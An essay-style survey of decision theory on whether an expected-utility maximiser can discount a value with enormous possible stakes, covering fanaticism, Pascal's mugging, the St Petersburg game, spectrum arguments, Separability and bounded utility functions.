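# Whether an expected-utility maximiser can consistently discount a value that would otherwise decide every choice

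## How one value can decide every choice, and what consistency requires

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her choices will bring about. Under its best-known rule, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. Few people would dispute this rule for most everyday choices, but it causes problems when nothing limits how much value an outcome can have. One value, such as the number of people who might live in the far future, can then have stakes so large that it decides every choice the agent faces, even if she has almost no chance of affecting it. Philosophers and economists have proposed many ways to reduce such a value's influence, and they disagree about whether any of them leaves the agent with consistent preferences.

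### The takeover point

Suppose an agent must choose between two rescue programmes. One saves 1,000 lives for certain. The other has a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of saving V lives, and otherwise saves nobody. Decision theorists call each option a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A prospect's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If value is the number of lives saved, the sure programme has an expected value of 1,000 and the gamble has an expected value of 10⁻¹² × V. The gamble has the higher expected value when V exceeds 10¹⁵, which is more than a hundred thousand times the number of people now alive.

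People can easily reach this position by small steps. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, starts with a charity that saves one person for certain and a rival with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The rival saves ten people in expectation, and many donors would think it the better choice. But a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten in expectation, and so does a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. A donor who ranks charities by expected value has to treat all these gambles as equally good, and as better than saving one person for certain.

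A dominating value is one whose possible stakes are so large that it decides a maximiser's choices even at a tiny probability. Discounting it by a constant factor changes its exchange rate with other values, but large enough stakes still make up for any positive probability, however small. Suppose that the V lives in the gamble belong to people in the far future, the 1,000 belong to people alive today, and the agent thinks the future lives have too much influence on her. If she counts each future life as a millionth of a present one, the gamble is worth 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶ × V, and it wins once V exceeds 10²¹. With any other constant factor d above zero, it wins once V exceeds 10¹⁵/d, which is still finite.

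A constant discount factor could stop V from deciding every choice if the agent knew an upper limit on V. If V never exceeds 10²⁰, a factor of 10⁻⁶ keeps the agent from choosing the one-in-a-trillion gamble. But if the probability rises to one in a million, the agent again chooses the gamble once V passes 10¹⁵. The factor also has a drawback when there is no risk, since an agent who uses it would rather save two people today than a million later, even when both rescues are certain.

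Setting the factor to zero stops the dominating value from deciding every choice, however large V is, but it goes too far. An agent with a factor of zero is indifferent to pressing a button that saves V future lives for certain and makes nobody worse off. Presumably she wanted a discounting scheme that gives the dominating value less influence than its expected value would give it, without making her indifferent to it when nothing else is at stake.

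### Utility and the four axioms

Economists have long separated value from utility. An agent maximises the expectation of the numbers that her utility function assigns to outcomes, and these numbers need not be proportional to value. She might, for instance, maximise the expected square root of lives saved. The sure rescue then has a utility of about 31.6, and the gamble has an expected utility of 10⁻¹² × √V. She takes the gamble only when V exceeds 10²⁷, so the takeover point is far above 10¹⁵ but still exists. She can remove it through utility only if her utility function has an upper limit.

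Why should anyone maximise the expectation of anything, though? The standard answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It starts from four axioms about an agent's preferences between prospects:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
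- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A mixture here is a lottery with prospects as its prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks prospects exactly as she does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

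In the running example, the agent's utilities come from the gambles she would accept. We can assign saving nobody a utility of 0 and saving 1,000 people a utility of 1. Continuity guarantees that some probability of saving V lives, with nobody saved otherwise, is as good to her as saving the 1,000 for sure. If that probability is one in a trillion, saving V lives must have a utility of 10¹², because 10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1. So if she satisfies the axioms and turns down the one-in-a-trillion gamble however large V is, no number of lives saved can have a utility above 10¹² for her.

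The theorem proves less than people often think. It does not pick out a utility function. An agent can satisfy the axioms whether she counts lives one for one, takes square roots, or applies a constant factor of 10⁻⁶. Even a factor of zero is allowed, since a person can consistently not care about something. The theorem also shows only what follows if an agent obeys the axioms, not that she ought to obey them. And because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, it provides no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's, which is awkward for any scheme that treats a person's several values like separate voters.

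All four axioms have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions Completeness, asking whether an agent must be able to compare a world in which two more people can read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers think she need not, provided she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms.

The best-known challenge to Independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In a version with 100 lottery tickets, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the guaranteed $2,400. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. Within each choice, the 66 tickets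 pay the same whichever option one takes, so the switch violates Independence, though most people who make it do not feel that they have made a mistake.

Continuity matters most when the stakes are extreme. It implies that an agent who prefers an extra $10 to nothing would accept some small enough chance of death to get it. People take such a chance when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, though many of them object to the implication. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on how to interpret the theorem, still calls Continuity the theorem's weakest part. It points out that, on the harshest reading, someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small probability of immortality for the green socks.

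Without Continuity, an agent can rank her values in strict order of priority, so that a lower value counts only when the higher ones tie exactly. The essay credits Melvin Hausner with developing such a theory for the RAND Corporation in 1952. If she ranks present lives above future lives, she gives the wanted answers in the two rescues, taking the sure 1,000 at every V and still pressing the free button. But she would also give up the certain rescue of any number of future people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving one person today. Almost every real choice makes some small difference to a present person's chances, so exact ties would be rare and future lives would hardly ever count. If she reverses the order, future lives decide nearly everything.

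### Dominance and money pumps

The four axioms are demanding, and some writers who reject one of them still accept a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Under the principle, an agent should always prefer the dominating prospect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares an even chance of saving one life or three with an even chance of saving one life or two. Both are certain to save at least one life and have a 50% chance of saving at least two, but only the first can save three. We can therefore tell that the first is better without knowing how much better it is to save three lives than two.

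Stochastic dominance does not rank the two rescue programmes, because the sure one is far more likely to save at least 1,000 people and the gamble is more likely to save at least V. It does rank a gamble on V + 1 lives above a gamble on V at the same odds, and a chance of two in a trillion above a chance of one in a trillion at the same prize. An agent with a factor of zero violates even this principle. She is indifferent between saving V future lives and saving none, although she may agree that the world would be better with those people in it. Stochastic dominance rules out this defect and the four axioms do not, because only stochastic dominance ties preferences to the value of outcomes.

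A more practical test for inconsistency is whether someone could exploit it. A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent, following her preferences, ends up worse off than she could have been for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 considering three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B because the extra prestige costs him only $500, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige, so his preferences form a cycle.

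He starts with A. He pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to repeat the swaps.

The academic can escape this version of the pump if he knows from the outset that the dean will make three offers, because he can then reason backwards. At the last offer he would pay to move from B to A, so swapping C for B means ending up with A minus the bribe, and he prefers C to that. He therefore accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C. Gustafsson responds by rearranging the offers so that payment comes first. The academic holds A and can pay at once to keep it, which ends the offers. If he refuses, he can take B. If he refuses that too, he can choose between C and A. He knows that he would choose C over A at the last stage, so at the middle stage he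 would take B rather than end up with C. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means getting B, and since he prefers A minus a small sum to B, he pays. He could have kept A for nothing by turning down every offer.

Not everyone agrees that being exploitable in this way proves an agent irrational, but the money pump shows how many dollars cyclic preferences can cost her. Discounting schemes can easily produce such cycles. Suppose an agent discounts the dominating value only when two options differ widely in probability. Starting from a rescue that is sure to save 1,000 lives, she might accept a long series of swaps, each for a slightly riskier rescue that would save far more people, and still prefer the sure 1,000 lives to the last rescue in the series.

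### The mugger and the coin

The problem gets worse when somebody else can choose the stakes. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he does not get them, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven is supposed to make belief in God worthwhile at any odds. The mugger needs only a finite number of victims, which Yudkowsky writes as 3↑↑↑↑3 in a notation for repeated exponentiation. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7.6 trillion threes high.

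The mugger's threat is very unlikely, but its probability does not shrink nearly as fast as the number of victims grows. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of belief in which a hypothesis loses half its initial probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so naming that many victims makes the threat only slightly less probable than a more modest one. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by the number of victims would still give, he remarked, pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3. He worried about an AI designed to calculate this way, because it would lack the human instinct to dismiss the mugger. He said he had no satisfactory answer.

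Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise and added numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises that tomorrow he will use magic to give Pascal extra happy days in return. The wallet holds 10 livres, which Pascal values as much as one happy day. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, so a promise of 10¹⁶ days would be an even exchange. The mugger promises 10¹⁸ days, which gives Pascal an expected gain of nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

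A constant discount would not have helped Pascal. If he valued each magical day at a millionth of an ordinary one, the mugger could just as easily promise 10²⁴ of them instead of 10¹⁸, and the expected gain would be the same.

Pascal's real concession comes earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant, and Pascal answers with a single number. While they were haggling over money, Pascal had given larger promises lower probabilities. He put the chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet at perhaps one in 1,000, and the chance of getting back 2,000 times the contents at much less, since he doubted that the man had so much. Once the probability is fixed, the mugger only has to name a prize large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

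The St Petersburg game, which goes back to the eighteenth century, produces a similar result with no mugger and no doubt about the odds. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the game saves 2ⁿ lives. There is a probability of 1/2 of saving two people, 1/4 of saving four, 1/8 of saving eight, and so on, and every line of the calculation adds exactly one life to the total:

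½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An agent who maximises expected value must therefore prefer the game to saving 1,000 people for certain, although the game saves fewer than 1,000 in 511 cases out of 512. She must also prefer it to saving 10¹⁵ people for certain, although the game saves at least that many only about once in 560 trillion plays. Yet the game always saves a finite number of people.

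Expected value alone also cannot rank the game above a plainly worse version of it. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares the game with a copy that saves one person fewer at every possible outcome. The original stochastically dominates the copy, but both have infinite expected value. The basic von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not help, because it covers a finite set of outcomes and the game has infinitely many.

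### Fanaticism, and where a discount could enter

Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism, the thesis that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better. The size of the prize can depend on the sure good and the probability, so fanaticism does not imply that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives beats saving 1,000 for sure, only that some number of lives would be enough. An agent who maximises expected lives saved is a fanatic in this sense. So is one who maximises the expected square root of lives saved, though that agent needs a prize of more than 10²⁷ lives. Multiplying the value of the lives by any constant above zero does not stop either agent from being a fanatic.

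Opinions on the thesis differ. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, writes that pursuing tiny probabilities of enormous value over moderate sure things appears to be a counterexample to expected value theory. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, begins by comparing a long shot with a $2,000 donation for bednets that would certainly prevent one death from malaria. He sides with fanaticism because he finds the consequences of rejecting it harder to believe. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends an intermediate position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

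Anyone who wants to resist the gamble has to change the calculation that favours it. A dominating value's contribution to a choice is roughly the product of three numbers: the weight the agent gives that value against her others, the probability of the prize, and the utility of the prize. The probability can change in two different ways, so a discount could enter the calculation in four places.

She can put an upper limit on utility. If saving 1,000 people still has a utility of 1 and no outcome has a utility above 10¹¹, a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success is worth at most a tenth as much as the sure rescue, however large V becomes.

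She can keep her utility function unchanged and treat very small probabilities as zero. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, she treats the gamble as certain to save nobody. But a gamble with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is above the threshold, so V again has its full effect.

Changing her credences is different because it alters what she believes but not how she chooses. If she thinks a promise to save V lives has a probability of at most 100/V, she expects it to save at most 100 lives, however large V is, so she prefers the sure 1,000. Pascal reasoned this way while he was being offered money. This is a natural response to a stranger who makes large claims, but it does not help with a fair coin, because she already knows the odds.

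Alternatively, she can change the weights she gives her values. A constant weight fails, as the takeover point at 10²¹ showed, so the weight would have to depend on the size of the stakes. *VNM expected utility theory* describes a similar method for groups, which rescales each member's utilities to the same average and spread before adding them, so that nobody can dominate by "shouting giant numbers all the time". An agent could treat her own values as members of a group. The value she places on future lives would then have the same spread as each of her other values, whether V was 10¹⁵ or 10²¹, but the worth of each life would depend on which other outcomes she had included when she set the scale.

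## The view that a consistent agent must let the large value win

Some philosophers think the agent should make none of these changes and should take the gamble once V is large enough. They argue from principles that are weaker than expected value maximisation and that many people who would refuse the gamble accept in other contexts.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. If she accepts, he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

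| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks good on its own. The prize becomes ten times as large while its probability falls by only 0.1%. Yet after 50,000 trades she has swapped a certain year of life for a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²², and she will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to rank prospects must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

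- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: some finite payoff is always large enough to justify the gamble.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the size of a payoff makes up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity: the theory violates the axiom of Transitivity.

The proof follows the devil's method. Suppose a theory is not timid. Starting from any sure payoff, we can always find a larger payoff that makes up for a slight cut in probability, and repeat the step as often as we like. If each step cuts the probability by 0.1%, it falls below one in a trillion after 27,618 steps. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Smaller steps only lengthen the chain, to about 276,000 steps at 0.01% each.

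This kind of reasoning is called a spectrum argument. It shows that some prize is large enough, but not how large. Suppose a chain starts from 1,000 certain rescues and each step requires a prize ten times larger. By the time the probability reaches one in a trillion, the number of lives in the prize has more than 27,000 digits. An agent who maximises expected lives saved would take the same gamble for any prize above 10¹⁵ lives.

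Being cautious about risk does not necessarily break the chain. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious agent transforms probabilities before multiplying them by utilities. If she squares them, a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as 10⁻²⁴, and she takes the gamble on V lives only when V exceeds 10²⁷. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory never transforms a positive probability into zero. Some prize is therefore always large enough to make her take the gamble, unless utility has an upper limit.

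### Refusing one of the trades

An opponent of fanaticism can say that one of the devil's trades is bad. That may seem acceptable when the prize is more years of one's own life, since someone who can already expect ten billion happy years perhaps gains little from more. Francis, in *Summary*, a short introduction to the paradox, thinks timidity is much harder to accept when we choose on behalf of others. If each ticket saves ten times as many people as the one before, a timid agent must at some point turn down the chance to save a vast number of extra people to avoid a 0.1% cut in the probability of success.

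Beckstead and Thomas support the small steps with a second chain, in which each change is even easier to accept. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. Someone offers to improve the mechanism so that it saves 10,000, but 1% of the time the new version fails and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000 or, when it fails, 998. Each change multiplies the number of people a working mechanism saves by ten, and saves one fewer person if the mechanism fails, which has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody when it fails. A timid agent who prefers the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 must think that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, or give up transitivity.

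An expected-utility maximiser would have an explanation if her utility had an upper limit, because extra lives would add almost no utility once she was near the limit. The raffle shows what she must say about particular cases, but not that she contradicts herself.

If she gives up transitivity, she can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The philosopher Larry Temkin, for instance, denies that "better than" is always transitive. Francis finds this unattractive because, if each deal is better than the one before, it is hard to see how the last could fail to be better than the first. The ticket holder would also be like the academic who kept bribing his dean, since she would make all 50,000 trades and then pay the devil to get her original ticket back.

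The last ticket still feels like a terrible one. Wilkinson thinks we should not trust this feeling much, because people judge small probabilities badly. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict a defendant on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all. If people cannot feel the difference between 1% and zero, their feelings about a probability of 10⁻²² are unlikely to be reliable.

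This evidence weakens the intuition but does not refute it. Someone who has done the arithmetic, knows exactly how small 10⁻²² is, and still refuses the ticket is not making the jurors' mistake. The same research also casts some doubt on people's confidence in accepting the 0.1% cuts. Wilkinson considers the spectrum argument the least compelling of those he offers. He also argues that an agent who rejects fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

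### The same chances for everyone

Another argument for fanaticism rests on Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they give every individual the same chances of the same lives. The motivation for this principle is that we should care about people, so a change that affects no one's chances should not affect how good a prospect is. The argument does not require anyone to judge whether a larger prize makes up for a lower probability.

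Suppose that, besides the 1,000 people whom the earlier programme saves for certain, four groups of 1,001 people each are in danger. A random draw with four equally likely results, or states, decides which groups a rescuer can reach. A "spread" programme saves a different group in each state. A "gathered" programme saves all four groups in state 1 and nobody in the other three states.

| Group of 1,001 people | Spread programme saves them in | Gathered programme saves them in | Their chance under either |
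|---|---|---|---|
| A | State 1 | State 1 | 1/4 |
| B | State 2 | State 1 | 1/4 |
| C | State 3 | State 1 | 1/4 |
| D | State 4 | State 1 | 1/4 |
| Total saved | 1,001 in every state | 4,004 in state 1, otherwise nobody | |

The proof first compares the spread programme with the certain rescue. If it does not matter who the people are, saving 1,001 is better than saving 1,000, so the spread programme has the better outcome in every state. It is therefore better by Superdominance, the principle that a prospect is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is better than every possible outcome of the other. By Anteriority, the spread and gathered programmes are equally good, because everybody in the four groups has a one-in-four chance of survival under both, and the original 1,000 have none under either. By transitivity, a one-in-four chance of saving 4,004 people is better than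 saving 1,000 for certain.

The proof also works with more than four groups. With a trillion groups and a trillion equally likely states, it implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 1.001 × 10¹⁵ people is better than saving 1,000 for certain. An agent who maximises expected lives saved has almost the same threshold, preferring the gamble when it could save more than 10¹⁵ people, although no premise mentions expected value. The proof is also harder to escape by denying transitivity, because it compares only three prospects, so one cannot object that small differences have built up over thousands of steps.

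Tarsney gives a more general version of the argument, though he does not in the end accept it, about groups of new people instead of people in danger. It replaces the claim that saving 1,001 is better than saving 1,000 with the premise that, when one outcome is worse than another, adding enough good lives to the worse one can always make it the better of the two. Someone who thinks that no number of happy lives can outweigh certain kinds of suffering would reject this premise, as would someone who thinks we cannot compare populations of different sizes. But a wide range of other views satisfy it, including some on which each extra life adds much less value than the one before.

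Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* reaches a similar conclusion from a slightly different principle. In his example, a volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. The captain of the only rescue boat is sure to reach the small island but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Kowalczyk then supposes that the captain has lost the address book, so that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Each then has a 1/5 (3/15) chance of survival if the boat goes to the small island, and a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance if it goes to the large one, so everyone has a better chance if the captain heads for the large island.

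Kowalczyk then gives the captain his address book back. The same number of people survive in each state of the sea as before, and it should not matter who they are, so heading for the large island must still be better. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, the comparison is between n/(n + m) and pm/(n + m). Heading for the large island is better whenever pm is greater than n, which is true for any p above zero if m is large enough.

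This argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on how any individual should weigh the size of a benefit against its probability. Each person just has a larger or smaller chance of survival. Kowalczyk notes that even someone who ignores tiny risks in her own life can agree that a larger chance is better. So can someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off and has no sympathy for utilitarianism. An agent who ignores small probabilities when deciding what is best overall will disagree, but she must then disregard a chance of rescue that no individual on the large island would want her to disregard.

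Kowalczyk suggests that the gamble feels wrong, even if the argument is sound, because in practice we never know tiny probabilities precisely. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, which amounts to 1.25 lives in expectation. If that probability could be off by one in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25 lives. A fanatic should therefore be unsure whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. This is a reasonable explanation of the unease about actual long shots, but not of the unease about the devil's tickets, where the probabilities are given as part of the story.

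### Lives that the choice does not affect

Rejecting fanaticism can also make an agent's choices depend on people she cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas, who do not side with fanaticism, count this among the drawbacks of timidity, and Wilkinson uses a similar point to defend fanaticism. Suppose a timid agent does not prefer a 10% chance of saving a trillion and one thousand people to a 10.01% chance of saving 1,000. Now suppose that in the cases covered by the 10%, someone in a distant galaxy will rescue 1,000 of these people whatever she does. She then chooses only between a 10% chance of saving a trillion people and a 0.01% chance of saving 1,000. The first is clearly better. But the total numbers of survivors, and their probabilities, are the same as before, so she still does not prefer it, although she would if there were no distant rescue. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid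 theory has this consequence in some case like this one, provided that lives in remote places count as much as lives nearby.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the principle behind the example Separability. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if and only if it is still better when we add the same unaffected lives, or the same uncertain prospect of them, to both. He gives a short proof that leads from this principle to fanaticism. The version below has four equally likely states. The numbers are people saved, and the background is a rescue in another galaxy that the agent cannot influence.

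| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gamble | 4,001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Certain rescue + background | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Gamble + background | 4,001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

With the background included, the certain rescue gives equal chances of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 survivors, and the gamble gives equal chances of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,001. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance. By Separability, removing the background doesn't change the order, so a one-in-four chance of saving 4,001 people is better than saving 1,000 for certain. With a trillion states, and a background that rises by 1,000 from each state to the next, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ + 1 people is also better than saving 1,000 for certain.

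Russell's general proof also needs Compensation, his name for the premise that enough good in one region can make up for a loss in another. This premise is built into the table, which adds up lives wherever they are. Someone could deny Compensation by claiming that each galaxy can hold only a limited amount of value, but then moving happy people from one galaxy to another could make the world better or worse.

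Wilkinson's defence relies on a weaker form of Separability, which applies only when the agent knows the background exactly. He adapts an old objection to the view that we should maximise average welfare, which is that it would make our choices depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. It would be strange if a choice between two charities today depended on whether a million more people had flourished there.

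His final argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose an agent refuses a long-shot gamble in favour of a sure benefit. If she is uncertain enough about how much good and bad the past contained, the gamble together with the past can stochastically dominate the sure benefit together with the past, even when the past has no connection with either option. She must then prefer the gamble. But if she spent years studying the Indus Valley until she knew exactly what happened, she would refuse the gamble, by the weaker form of Separability. She knows this in advance, because it holds whatever she discovers. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism, because she should not need to do the research before making a judgement that every possible discovery would lead her to.

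Russell identifies the extra principle that Wilkinson needs here: if one option is not better than another given any possible answer to a question, it is not better before we know the answer. He finds both this principle and Separability plausible, but shows that both contradict the other premises once prospects can have infinitely many possible outcomes. The four-state proof still works if Separability covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes. But he cannot find a good reason for this restriction, since the thought that unaffected lives are irrelevant seems to apply just as well in the infinite case.

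He also repairs Wilkinson's argument, but the repaired version has a weaker conclusion. It replaces the principle about discoveries with the Sure Thing Principle, which is related to Independence and lets us compare two options while ignoring any event in which they are equally good. Together with stochastic dominance, the principle about known backgrounds, and a few assumptions about how values compare, the Sure Thing Principle implies that an agent must be fanatical about gains or losses, though not necessarily both.

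One of Russell's examples shows how avoiding fanaticism about gains can lead to fanaticism about losses. Suppose an agent's utility for n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ. It rises from −1 towards 0 as n grows, so no number of happy lives is worth an extreme gamble. Adding the same k lives to every outcome divides all her utilities by 2ᵏ, so a known background never changes her ranking. Negative values of n represent unhappy lives. Ten of them have a utility of −1,024, and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion. She would therefore accept ten unhappy lives for certain rather than run a one-in-a-million risk of thirty, which makes her far more fanatical about losses than someone who maximises expected value.

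### The Great Escape

Anteriority and Separability both imply that it does not matter whether good things for different people, or in different places, happen in the same state of the world or in different ones. Tarsney doubts this. In the example with four groups, the spread programme is certain to save 1,001 people, while the gathered programme has a 75% chance of saving nobody. An agent who wants to be sure that somebody survives has a reason to prefer the spread programme, even though it gives no individual a better chance.

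He supports this with a case called the Great Escape. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. Humanity has time to build one spacecraft, which could carry a few people to another star. Engineers have two designs for its drive, and which one works depends on which of two equally likely physical theories is true. The theories also differ about the size of the universe. If Theory 1 is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, all too far away for us ever to meet. If Theory 2 is true, the universe is much smaller and probably contains no other intelligent life.

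| | Theory 1 is true | Theory 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Build Design 1 | Humanity survives, and so do millions of other civilisations | Humanity dies out, and the universe is probably left without intelligent life |
| Build Design 2 | Humanity dies out, but millions of other civilisations survive | Humanity survives, probably alone |

The crew would be the same either way, and nobody can say that any particular person, present or future, has a better chance under one design than the other. Anteriority therefore implies that the two designs are equally good. Tarsney nevertheless thinks it entirely reasonable to prefer Design 2, because it almost guarantees that intelligent life will continue somewhere. He would allow people to choose it even if it meant a small extra tax on everyone now alive.

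A defender of Anteriority can reply that the tax makes this preference look worse. Everyone alive would pay it, and nobody would get a better chance of anything. If we care about life in the universe because we care about the beings who live it, it is hard to say for whose sake we would be paying.

Tarsney answers that this reply depends on matching individuals across possible outcomes. We can ask how well each person fares within an outcome, but he doubts that there is any deep fact about which person in one possible world is the same as a given person in another. Without such facts, we cannot compare prospects by considering each individual's chances in turn. We have to judge how good each outcome is as a whole, and then an agent can reasonably care about how likely the world is to reach some minimum level of value.

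Tarsney's doubt is more convincing for future people than for living ones. The islanders in Kowalczyk's example already exist, and each of them will either survive or die, so it is fairly clear what chance each one has. But the world has only about eight billion people, enough for about eight million groups of 1,001. With living people alone, the proof from Anteriority can therefore only reach a one-in-eight-million chance of saving everybody. To reach one in a trillion, it must include people who do not yet exist, for whom the doubt is most plausible.

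Separability does not depend on matching individuals, so this doubt does not apply to it, but the Great Escape is still a problem for it. If there were no other civilisations under either theory, the two designs would offer the same chances and the tax would count against Design 2. Design 2 becomes attractive only when we add distant civilisations that nobody can affect. A defender of Separability has to say that people who would pay the tax are mistaken.

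Tarsney claims only that preferring Design 2 is reasonable, not that everyone must prefer it. If he is right, an agent who is indifferent between the designs can still be a fanatic, but she cannot use Anteriority or Separability to show that every other rational agent must be one.

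## The view that utility should have an upper limit

An agent can refuse the one-in-a-trillion gamble for every V if her utility function has an upper limit, which decision theorists call being bounded. Bounding utility is the most orthodox way to discount a dominating value, because the agent still maximises expected utility. Most critics accept that it is consistent but object to the choices it implies, especially when a great many lives are already safe.

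### A function that levels off

Suppose the agent gives saving v lives a utility of

u(v) = v / (v + 10⁶)

Saving nobody then has a utility of 0, and saving a million people has a utility of 1/2. As v grows, utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 1,000 people has a utility of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V lives has an expected utility below 10⁻¹², whether V is 10¹⁵ or the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3. Saving 1,000 people for certain has about a billion times that expected utility. She prefers it to any gamble whose chance of success is one in 1,001 or less.

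This agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which don't restrict the shape of her utility function. She also avoids the problems of an agent with a discount factor of zero. Because her function never stops rising, she presses the button that saves V future lives with no downside, and she prefers a gamble on V + 1 lives to a gamble on V at the same odds. When the numbers are small, she behaves almost like someone whose utility is proportional to the number of lives saved. To her, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 9.99 times as much as saving one person for certain.

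She does not escape Pascal's mugger completely. As Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a tiny chance of getting close to the limit is still worth something, so she would pay him something, but not much. If she thinks the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, no promise he makes is worth more to her than a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving one person. Naming a larger number does not help him, though Kosonen adds that he might still take all her money by repeating the offer.

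### Menger's game and Savage's postulates

The four axioms allow an upper limit on utility but don't require one, since an agent who values every additional life equally can also satisfy them. The argument for requiring a limit comes from games with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game.

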